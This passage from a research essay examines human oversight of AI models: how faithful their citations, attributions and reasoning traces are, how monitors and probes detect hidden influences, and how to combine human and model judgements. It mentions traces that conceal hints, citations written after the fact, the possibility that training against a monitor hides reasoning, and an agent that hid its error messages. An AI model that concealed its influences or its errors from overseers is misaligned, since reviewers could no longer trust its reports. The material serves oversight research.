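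Looking for omissions is harder to justify. Nothing in the text shows the reviewer where to look, so she may have to do the whole task herself. If that takes 15 minutes and also finds 70% of errors, it is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 36%. If the actual chance is 20%, even a reviewer who judged the model's reliability perfectly would skip the search and let omissions through. Warning her about overtrust wouldn't change that, but making the search faster would.

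None of these experiments varied only the effort of checking, so this explanation still needs a direct test. If correct, it would explain why the message about the unusual apartment worked, since the message showed people where to look. An argument against the model's answer might help too if it points to something specific that the model neglected. But when a model writes the arguments on both sides, it can use only the information it has. If the patient has told only his doctor about his kidney disease, neither argument will include it.

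## Can anyone say reliably what a model relied on?

A developer can usually say reliably what a model received, but not what it relied on. Researchers call a citation or explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's output, and many are not very faithful. This table lists disclosures from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Disclosure | How someone can check it | What stays uncertain |
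|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | Read the system's log | Whether each input affected the output |
| Feature attribution | Repeat the calculation | Whether the credit belongs to this input or to a related one |
| Citation | Read the cited passage | Whether the model needed the passage to reach its answer |
| Reasoning trace | Change the input and see whether the answer changes | What the trace leaves out, and which of its steps mattered |

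A list of inputs shows what a model had access to, but not what it used. For example, a log may show that a language model retrieved five documents when its answer came from none of them. The list is also incomplete for a language model, because the model can also use facts learned in training.

### Credit for inputs that vary together

Anyone with access to a model can recalculate its feature attributions, but correlated inputs can make the scores misleading. Suppose a house-price model receives a house's floor area and its number of rooms, but only floor area affects its predictions. For one large house, it predicts $40,000 more than average. Large houses tend to have many rooms, so someone who knew only the number of rooms would expect a prediction $36,000 above average. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the inputs could become known:

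| Input | Added if known first | Added if known second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | $40,000 | $4,000 | $22,000 |
| Number of rooms | $36,000 | $0 | $18,000 |

The number of rooms gets almost half the credit, although changing it would never change the prediction. A reviewer who sees these scores may assume that the model has already taken the number of rooms into account.

Another version of SHAP fills in the unknown input with values from other houses, whatever the known input is. That version would correctly give floor area the full $40,000. However, it has to run the model on implausible houses, such as a mansion with one room, for which the predictions may be meaningless. Credit can also switch between inputs when a developer retrains the model. The retrained model might rely on the number of rooms instead of floor area and predict nearly the same prices for ordinary houses,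 yet all the credit would move to the number of rooms. The two models would predict different prices for a large house with few rooms, which is the kind of unusual case where a reviewer most needs to know what the model used.

Correlated inputs can also make one reason look like several. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) ranked the features of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis by how much each would help a simulated reader who saw no other feature. The top five were the home's size and its numbers of bathrooms, rooms, bedrooms and floors, which all partly measure size. A real reader who saw this list might count the home's size five times. When the researchers instead chose each feature for what it added to those already chosen, the simulated reader's error with five features was about 25% lower.

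### Sources that support an answer and sources that produced it

For language models, a direct test is to remove part of the text that a model received and measure how the output changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a general method:

1. Divide the text into pieces, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences and calculate how likely the model now is to write the same statement.
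3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit an equation that predicts the log-odds of the statement from which sentences remained.
5. Use each sentence's weight in the equation as its score.

The equation has the form:

log-odds of the statement = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d

Here s₁ is 1 if the first sentence remained and 0 if not, w₁ is its score, and d is the number of sentences. The fitting method sets most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This reduces the number of rounds of removal needed. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer.

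ContextCite has trouble when sources repeat each other. Suppose two documents give the same dose, and the model has a 90% chance of stating that dose if it has either document and a 10% chance if it has neither. A simpler test that removes one document at a time would show no change, wrongly suggesting that neither matters. ContextCite removes several pieces at once, so it would detect that the documents matter. But its equation adds up a separate effect for each document, so it would overstate how much the answer depends on each one. If the equation were fitted equally to all four combinations of documents present and missing, it would predict a 75% chance with one document missing, when the true chance is 90%. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, which outsiders can't always get.

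Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between sources that support a statement and sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, the text may contain no support for the statement, but removing sentences can still identify the one it misread. A reviewer checking whether an answer is true needs a source that supports it, even if the model didn't use that source. She also needs to know whether the model used a piece of evidence, so that she doesn't count it twice.

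A model can cite a document that supports its statement without having relied on that document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of documents it retrieves.) A model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that agrees. The citation is correct, and it looks the same as a citation of a document the model relied on. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and estimated that it affected up to 57% of citations in their experiment. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations can't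 show what produced the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model. They copied four words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage that it hadn't cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

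The copied words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also found that such rates can mislead without a control. In one version of the test, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but only because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited for another sentence. Their figures are therefore hard to compare with the earlier 57%.

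The true rate of unfaithful citation could be higher than 15%, because the test catches only citations that four words can change. A model might keep citing the article about Ledger even though it answered from memory. Training for accuracy doesn't seem to solve the problem. Other developers had trained three search agents from the same model with rewards for correct answers, and these agents were about as easy to mislead, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points.

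### What reasoning traces leave out

The usual test of a reasoning trace starts with a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask it once without help and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

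Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged them in 70% of these cases on average, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
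| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion is probably the closest to what happens in a review. If a doctor tells a model that she suspects sepsis and the model agrees, its trace may give only medical reasons. Its answer could then look like a second opinion, as the sepsis alerts did.

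A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A reviewer who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of these influences. Several leading developers show users a summary instead of the full trace, and the summary may also omit these influences.

The higher average in 2026 doesn't show that traces have become more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, and DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. The scoring method also matters. The 70% average came from an AI judge that accepted a trace only if it depended on the hint. A second method, which began with keyword rules that accepted any mention of the hint, gave 83% for the same answers. When the hint was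 the professor's opinion, the two methods gave 54% and 97%. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, concludes that faithfulness as currently measured is not an objective property of a model.

Hint tests may also make traces look less faithful than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that a trace can leave out the hint and still be faithful by other measures. Giving models more room to reason raised mentions of the hint to as much as 90% in some settings, and some unmentioned hints changed the answer by changing the steps in the trace. A reviewer could check those steps even if she didn't know why the model had taken them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that eleven models tended to write down their use of a hint even when they could have used it without doing so. That is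 encouraging, but because the models don't need to write it down, they might stop if developers trained them against a monitor that penalised it.

The information that matters to a reviewer often reaches a model through a search or a database, and traces seem to be less complete about information that arrives this way. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences. For example, a model might comment on a county's vote about resettling Afghan refugees after seeing signs of the user's politics. They put each clue, in the same wording, either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails.

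Every model was less likely to record a decision to tailor its answer in the trace when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with clues from tools. Telling models to name the source of each relevant piece of information narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded less about clues in the user's message. A hospital therefore can't assume that such an instruction will make a trace complete, though the experiment tested preferences, not medical facts.

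Gema and colleagues also used another AI, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. It had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 when given the user's request, the clue, the answer and the trace. The trace contributed no more than 0.02 of that, so a monitor that already has the inputs and the output may gain little from it.

All these tests look for influences that a trace omits, but a trace can also describe reasoning that made no difference to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. If a trace discusses the patient's lack of a cough at that stage, the doctor may wrongly conclude that the diagnosis depends on it.

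A model's internal activity may be a better guide than its trace. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts something about a language model from the numbers inside it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes how Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote anything did as well as an AI monitor that read the whole trace, and probes applied afterwards did better.

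Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the probes with an AI monitor, not with human reviewers, and no one seems to have published a test of whether a probe's output helps people correct a model. To train a probe to detect whether a model used the notes, a hospital would also need example cases where it already knew whether the model had used them. It could get these by removing the notes and rerunning the model.

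### What a choice of highlights tells the reader

The choice of facts shown on a screen can mislead even when every fact is true. In Guo and Spiess's model, an algorithm has access to all the features of a case but can highlight only a few (at most k). A person sees the highlighted values, estimates the rest and makes a decision. The algorithm and the person have the same objective, so there is no incentive for deception.

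Guo and Spiess compare two kinds of reader. Let X be all the features of the case, I the set that the algorithm highlights and X_I their values. The readers' beliefs about the case are:

naive reader: P(X | X_I)

sophisticated reader: P(X | X_I, the algorithm chose I)

A naive reader takes the highlighted values at face value, while a sophisticated reader also knows the rule for choosing highlights and asks why the algorithm chose those values.

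Suppose a case has two features: A, which is 0 or 1, and B, which is 0 or 9. All four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm can show only one feature. It follows a rule: show A if A + B is odd, and show B otherwise. The readers then estimate the hidden feature:

| Case | Shown | Sophisticated estimate | Naive estimate | Naive reader's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | B = 0 | A = 0 | A = 0.5 | 0.25 |
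| A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1 | B = 0 | B = 4.5 | 20.25 |
| A = 0, B = 9 | A = 0 | B = 9 | B = 4.5 | 20.25 |
| A = 1, B = 9 | B = 9 | A = 1 | A = 0.5 | 0.25 |

The sophisticated reader is always exactly right, because the choice of feature works as a code. The naive reader's average error is 10.25. If the algorithm always showed B, both readers would have an average error of 0.25. The coded rule therefore adds 10 to the naive reader's average error, and this increase grows without limit as the range of B increases.

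Designing for a naive reader when the actual reader is sophisticated also causes avoidable error. If both features could be 0 or 9, the best rule for a naive reader would show the same feature every time, for an error of 20.25. A sophisticated reader would have the same error under that rule, while a coded rule could have reduced hers to zero. But she does no worse than the naive reader, so designing for naive readers is safer when a designer doesn't know who will use the system. It is also easier, because an algorithm can try every small set of features. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even with yes-or-no features and a single highlight, which means that no efficient general method is known.

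Real reviewers rarely know the rule for choosing highlights, so they have to guess what an omission means. If a screen highlights three facts about a patient and none concerns the kidneys, the kidneys may be normal, the model may not have the test result, or the result may have ranked below the three facts shown. A doctor who assumes the kidneys are normal may miss kidney failure. In the housing data, simulated readers who tried to learn from the choice of highlights did slightly worse than those who didn't, probably because the statistical model behind their inferences didn't quite fit real homes.

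Highlights chosen separately for each home worked much better than a fixed list. With ten features, they cut the naive reader's error to 0.16 of what it was with nothing shown, compared with 0.39 for the best reported fixed list. Showing all 43 available features cut it only to 0.24.

This result may not hold when highlights are used in a real review, because the algorithm in the simulation had each home's market value. It couldn't show that value to the reader, but it picked features that moved the reader's estimates closer to it. An algorithm in use has only its own prediction. If it chose highlights in the same way, it would lead the reader towards that prediction even when the prediction was wrong, and without displaying it.

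A display that works well for people with no other information may not work for a doctor who has just examined the patient. Guo and Spiess prove that extra information never makes a sophisticated reader less accurate on average, but their proof doesn't extend to naive readers.

The most helpful highlights may also differ from the features that matter most to the model. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an algorithm chooses which of three tests a doctor sees. The first test is the most informative, with a true weight of 0.3, but the doctor gives it a weight of 0.8. She weighs the other two correctly or nearly so. Her average squared error is 0.14 with no tests, 0.25 with all three and 0.09 with only the second and third. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore hide the most informative test. If she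 could learn its true weight after one use, showing all three would give a lower total error by the third patient.

Designers should therefore not present helpful highlights as a list of what the model relied on. From such a list, the doctor in this example would conclude that the model hadn't used the first test. If she later saw that test's result, she would count it twice, because the model's prediction already included it.

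### How false reliance statements change a reviewer's estimate

A false statement about what a model used can lead a reviewer to count evidence twice or leave it out. In the earlier example, the patient's scan multiplies the odds of disease by 4 and the patient's history divides them by 6, so the right estimate is 40%. This time, the doctor relies on the AI to read the scan and knows the history herself.

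| What the AI used | What the doctor believes it used | AI's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Right estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and history | Scan only | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Scan only | Scan and history | 80% | 80% | 40% |

In the first row, the doctor divides the odds by 6 again because she thinks the AI didn't use the history. If the hospital orders a further test whenever the chance of disease is above 20%, she won't order one. In the second row, she thinks the AI already used the history, so she accepts its 80% and treats a patient who probably doesn't have the disease. Both mistakes make the odds wrong by a factor of 6. Either false statement does more damage when her private information is stronger.

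A trace that omits a real influence can cause the first mistake. A citation to a document the model didn't need, or a high attribution score for an unused input, can cause the second. The second is probably harder for a hospital to notice, because a doctor who leaves the history out agrees with the AI, and the record shows only that she approved its answer. A doctor who counts the history twice disagrees with the AI, which may prompt someone to look at the case again.

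## When is it better to keep human and model judgements apart?

Keeping the judgements apart works best when reviewers can judge a case without help and someone later learns the right answer. A hospital or developer records the reviewer's judgement before she sees the model's, or never shows her the model's. It then uses a fixed rule to combine the two judgements, or to assign each case to the reviewer or the model. Nobody has to know what the model relied on, so an unfaithful citation or explanation can't mislead the reviewer. Separation helps much less when reviewers have to check work they couldn't have done themselves.

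Suppose a hospital has records of 500 patients for whom a doctor, without seeing the AI's estimate, put the chance of a disease at 40% and the AI put it at 80%. If 200 of them turned out to have the disease, the right estimate for the next such patient is 40%. At a hospital where the doctors' evidence overlaps less with the AI's, the right estimate might be 60%. Both hospitals can account for the overlap this way without working out which evidence the doctor and the AI shared. If the doctor had seen the AI's 80% first and then written 73%, the hospital couldn't tell how much of her estimate came from the AI.

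When the judgements are kept apart, a person has to judge every case in full, including the easy ones, and gets no help in finding what she overlooked. The rule for combining the judgements needs many past cases with known outcomes. It also treats every estimate of 40% the same, so a doctor who knows an unusual and decisive fact can only reflect it in her estimate.

### How people and AI perform together

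In most experiments, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides, and the results are often disappointing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

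| Experiments | Difference from the better of person and AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

One earlier experiment shows how much relative skill matters. It used the same procedure on two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

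In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. The negative average is therefore evidence against that arrangement, but not evidence that separation works. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the 95% interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest that the losses were disappearing, but they returned in an update limited to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on the 171 results that included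 the AI's performance on its own, and it shrinks to 0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded.

In the update, combinations did better by both measures when people and AI divided the work. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, an association not found in 2024. Both findings are tentative, because experiments in which people and AI divided the work or the AI gave explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of features they tested.

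### Recording a first judgement

The smallest change to the usual arrangement is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 online workers predict how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. Each worker judged 50 defendants and always made a prediction before any advice appeared. The groups differed in when they then saw an algorithm's prediction. A score of 1 would mean perfect predictions:

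| When the algorithm's prediction appeared | Score | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| When a statistical model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The statistical model in the fourth row received the defendant's details, the algorithm's prediction and the worker's first prediction. It was trained on past cases to predict when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth, and it showed the advice 37% of the time. Workers in this group did slightly better than those who always saw the advice. They also accepted far more of the advice they saw, but probably not mainly because it was well timed, since workers accepted almost as much when it appeared at random.

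The selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. Those who received it wrongly rated fewer defendants as high-risk, but missed 51% of the defendants who did break their release terms, compared with 36% for people who never saw advice. A court might not accept that trade-off, even with a better average score. The last row is an upper limit, since no real system can determine in advance when its advice is right.

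People who record their own judgement first can still change it for the worse after seeing a model's. Noti and Chen reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people always made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. People's first predictions were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those, seeing the algorithm's prediction made theirs worse. Because the first predictions were recorded, a rule could still have used the more accurate ones.

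Reviewers' first judgements can also become less independent over a series of cases. In the 2022 experiment, workers who always saw advice made first predictions that were much closer in overall pattern to the algorithm's than those of workers who never saw it. The difference from the algorithm was 0.32 with constant advice and 0.92 without it, on a measure where 0 means identical patterns. Some of this was useful learning, because the first predictions of workers who always saw advice also became more accurate. But a reviewer who has learned to imitate a model may contribute less of her own information, even if she writes down her answer before seeing the model's. An organisation could check for this by having some reviewers work without advice throughout.

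### Asking only for an adjustment

Another option is to ask people only how much to adjust the model's forecast for information the model lacks, and let a rule apply the adjustment. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* reports experiments with students and online workers in which this produced more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast. The advantage grew when people made larger random errors in using the information the algorithm already had, and shrank when they made larger errors in using their private information.

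An example shows why. Suppose a private fact typically changes demand by 40 units, so an algorithm that ignores it is typically off by 40. A forecaster makes random errors of 30 units in judging the public information. The rule gives her answer whatever weight has worked best in the past, with these results:

| Her typical error with the private fact | Final error if she gives a full forecast | Final error if she gives only an adjustment |
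|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 18 |
| 60 | 34 | 33 |

An adjustment avoids the 30-unit error, but that helps little if she barely knows what the private fact implies. In either case, the rule can improve on the algorithm by giving an unreliable answer little weight. People weighing the evidence themselves may give such an answer too much weight, although in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, steering participants towards a similar adjustment cut their errors by 34%.

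This option still requires telling the forecaster which information the algorithm used, though she doesn't need to see its prediction. If the algorithm has partly inferred the private fact from its inputs, her adjustment will count that part twice. A rule fitted to past outcomes can correct for this on average, by applying perhaps 60% of each adjustment.

### Estimating the overlap

Averaging separate judgements is simple and sometimes works well. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than groups of only professionals or only models, because people and models made different errors. But when judgements rely on some of the same information, a plain average gives that information too much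 weight, as *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* explains.

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes a correction called pivoting, in which each person gives her own answer and predicts the average answer of the others. Suppose many forecasters have read a report that predicts sales of 100, and each also has an independent estimate. The independent estimates average 60, which is close to the truth because their errors cancel out. Each forecaster averages the report's figure with her independent estimate, so their answers average 80.

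When a forecaster predicts the others' answers, she knows that they read the same report but doesn't know their independent estimates, so she assumes that these match her own final answer on average. The predictions average 90, halfway between the report's 100 and the average final answer of 80. Because the predictions are higher than the answers, an analyst can tell that the shared report pulled the answers up and that they need correcting downwards. If the analyst also knew how much weight the forecasters gave the report, she could work back to the average independent estimate of 60.

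A hospital might adapt pivoting by asking doctors what they expect the AI to report. If a doctor expects the AI to report an 80% chance of disease for a scan and it does, she has learned almost nothing. If it reports a lower chance than she expected, that is evidence against the disease. The radiologists who double-counted tended to miss such evidence. The idea would need testing, since pivoting comes from research on groups of people, and a doctor may not be able to predict an AI's answers well.

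Human and model judgements can also be combined only in some cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* uses people's judgements where they can tell apart cases that an algorithm cannot, as the emergency physicians could. In other cases, a rule can leave their judgements out.

### Dividing cases by confidence

Each case can be assigned to either a person or the model based on the model's confidence. The DeepMind study reached 91.3% accuracy with a split of this kind. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues give a general method for choosing the split and test whether people should see the AI's prediction on the cases they receive.

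The method needs one main measurement, V(x). This is how often people classify a statement correctly when they see the AI's probability, x, that the statement is true. The AI's probabilities must be calibrated, so the AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer then takes four steps:

1. Show people the AI's probabilities for cases with known answers, and estimate V(x).
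2. Let the AI decide wherever its own accuracy is higher than V(x), and give people the rest.
3. Use the shape of V(x) to decide how much of the AI's prediction people should see.
4. Predict the accuracy of the whole system from V(x) and how often the AI gives each probability.

The third step works because concealing a prediction amounts to replacing it with an average. People in the experiment were right about 73% of the time when they saw a probability of 24%, 64% of the time when they saw 57%, and 79% of the time when they saw 81%. Suppose 42% of a batch of statements have a probability of 24% and the rest have 81%, so the average is 57%. People would be right about 76% of the time if they saw the individual probabilities, but 64% of the time if they saw only the average. When V(x) dips in the middle like this, showing the exact probability is best. If confident predictions made people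 much lazier, the curve could have a different shape that made hiding some predictions better.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw probabilities from GPT-4o and could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. They did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy the AI.

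In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested five policies on about 2,000 other people. The researchers' forecasts for all five were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The table also includes the AI alone for comparison. Times are averaged over all statements, including those that only the AI handled.

| Who decided | What people saw | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
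| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Share of these statements that were true | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People | One of three average probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | Share of all statements that were true | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| AI | – | 73.3% | None |

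When people decided every case, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, seeing its probability for the rest raised people's accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Those probabilities were close to 50%, so they gave people little useful information. Dividing the work also cut the time people spent by more than half, so how much is lost by keeping the judgements apart depends on how many cases people still have to judge.

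The researchers also fitted a statistical rule that combined the AI's probabilities with people's own. It was right 75.3% of the time, barely better than dividing the cases. But those people had already seen the AI's probability, so the result doesn't show how accurate such a rule could be if people made their judgements independently.

People and the AI shared less evidence in this task than they do in radiology. Among statements with the same true answer, the correlation between people's unaided probabilities and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20, perhaps because people could search the web and the AI couldn't. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the average probability they see, an assumption that is likely to fail when people and the AI share a lot of evidence. Even here, people without the AI's predictions did slightly better than forecast, probably because statements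 that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. In the radiology experiment, where radiologists and the AI had the same image, it would usually have been better not to show radiologists the prediction on the cases they received.

### What changes as the AI improves

Agarwal and colleagues also used V(x) to estimate how a newer model would change the division of work. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of statements on its own. The best policy would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. This would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people classified every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

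These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. They might trust a better model more, which would reduce the loss. But Sol can search the same web as they can, so its evidence may overlap with theirs more than before. Either way, dividing the cases helps only where people know something that the AI doesn't, and on this task they had little such knowledge. Also, when the researchers checked 20 statements that Sol seemed to have got wrong, they found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous for 12.

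### Advice designed around people's responses

A designer who wants people to make the decisions can instead choose recommendations by how they affect those decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, observe that the most accurate recommendation may not be the most useful. Their algorithm can recommend an action or make no recommendation, and people either follow or ignore the recommendations they get. The average loss from mistakes therefore comes from both the recommendations people follow and the decisions they make for themselves.

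Suppose an algorithm is given job applicants' personality types and a manager knows which roles they applied for. Among 100 applicants of one type, 60 applied for sales jobs, and 54 of those would be good employees. The other 40 applied for engineering jobs, and 10 of those would be good. Since 64 of the 100 would be good, "hire" is the recommendation most likely to be right. But the manager knows that sales applicants are nearly always good, so she hires them whatever the algorithm recommends. She is unsure about engineers, so she follows its recommendation for them.

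| Recommendation for this type | Mistakes about sales applicants | Mistakes about engineers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| None (she guesses about engineers) | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Don't hire | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The advice "Don't hire" works best because it is right for the applicants the manager needs help with, even though it is wrong for most of the group. She would make 64 mistakes if she followed it for everyone.

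McLaughlin and Spiess tested this approach in an online game in which people made 25 hiring decisions. Participants knew each applicant's role, and the algorithm used the applicant's personality type. The best algorithm was built on the assumption that people would follow advice only when they were uncertain. Participants who used it did better than people without advice and better than any algorithm could have done alone.

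The game made this easier than it would be at work, because the researchers knew exactly what information each side had. An employer would need records of unaided decisions to learn where managers make mistakes, and some evidence of when managers follow advice. The recommendations also no longer reliably show what the algorithm predicts. A manager who knew of a recommendation against hiring might conclude that the algorithm had detected a problem with the applicant, and then count that as evidence in a later decision.

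### When someone has to inspect the model's work

Defenders of disclosure can reply that comparing answers is only one kind of oversight. A reviewer who checks a long program or a week of an AI agent's work can't produce her own version first, and two programs can't be sensibly averaged. The 2024 meta-analysis left out tasks that people or AI can't do alone, so the losses it found when people and AI worked together don't show that inspection is useless for those tasks. Such combinations also seemed to do better when people created content than when they chose between options.

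Some failures are visible only in the work itself. A rater who independently judged the log from the agent that hid its error messages would miss the deception, and combining her opinion with the agent's report would not reveal it.

Dividing cases by confidence also means that nobody checks the cases the AI decides. Even a calibrated AI is wrong in about one in 20 of the cases where it reports 95% confidence, and its calibration may fail when the cases change. Having people judge a random sample of the confident cases, without seeing the AI's answers, would reveal whether errors had become more common. Someone would still have to examine the inputs and the AI's working to find the cause.

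The law may also require a person to decide, or at least to be able to understand and override the system. In the fact-checking experiment, withholding the AI's probability from people who had to decide every case lowered their accuracy by 3.5 points. A hospital bound by such a law could record the doctor's judgement before showing her the AI's, though she might still abandon a correct answer.

A reviewer who can do the task herself can form her own answer before she looks at the model's. For example, a doctor who calculates a drug dose herself will notice if the model's dose is different. She then needs to see the model's working to find out why. If the model used the wrong weight, it may have made the same mistake with the patient's other drugs.
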